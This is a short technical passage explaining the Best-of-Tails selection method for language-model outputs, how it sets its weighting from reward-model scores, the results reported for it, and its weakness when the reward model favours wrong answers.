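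Best-of-Tails estimates κ from the sampled scores for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule accordingly. The rule can fall between the linear weights of a chi-squared penalty and the exponential weights of a KL penalty. For example, an answer's weight might grow with the square of its score. Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails did better than best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But κ depends only on the reward model's scores and doesn't measure their accuracy. If the reward model gives its few highest scores to wrong answers, as it often did on BBH, a small κ would make the selection more aggressive when it should be more cautious.
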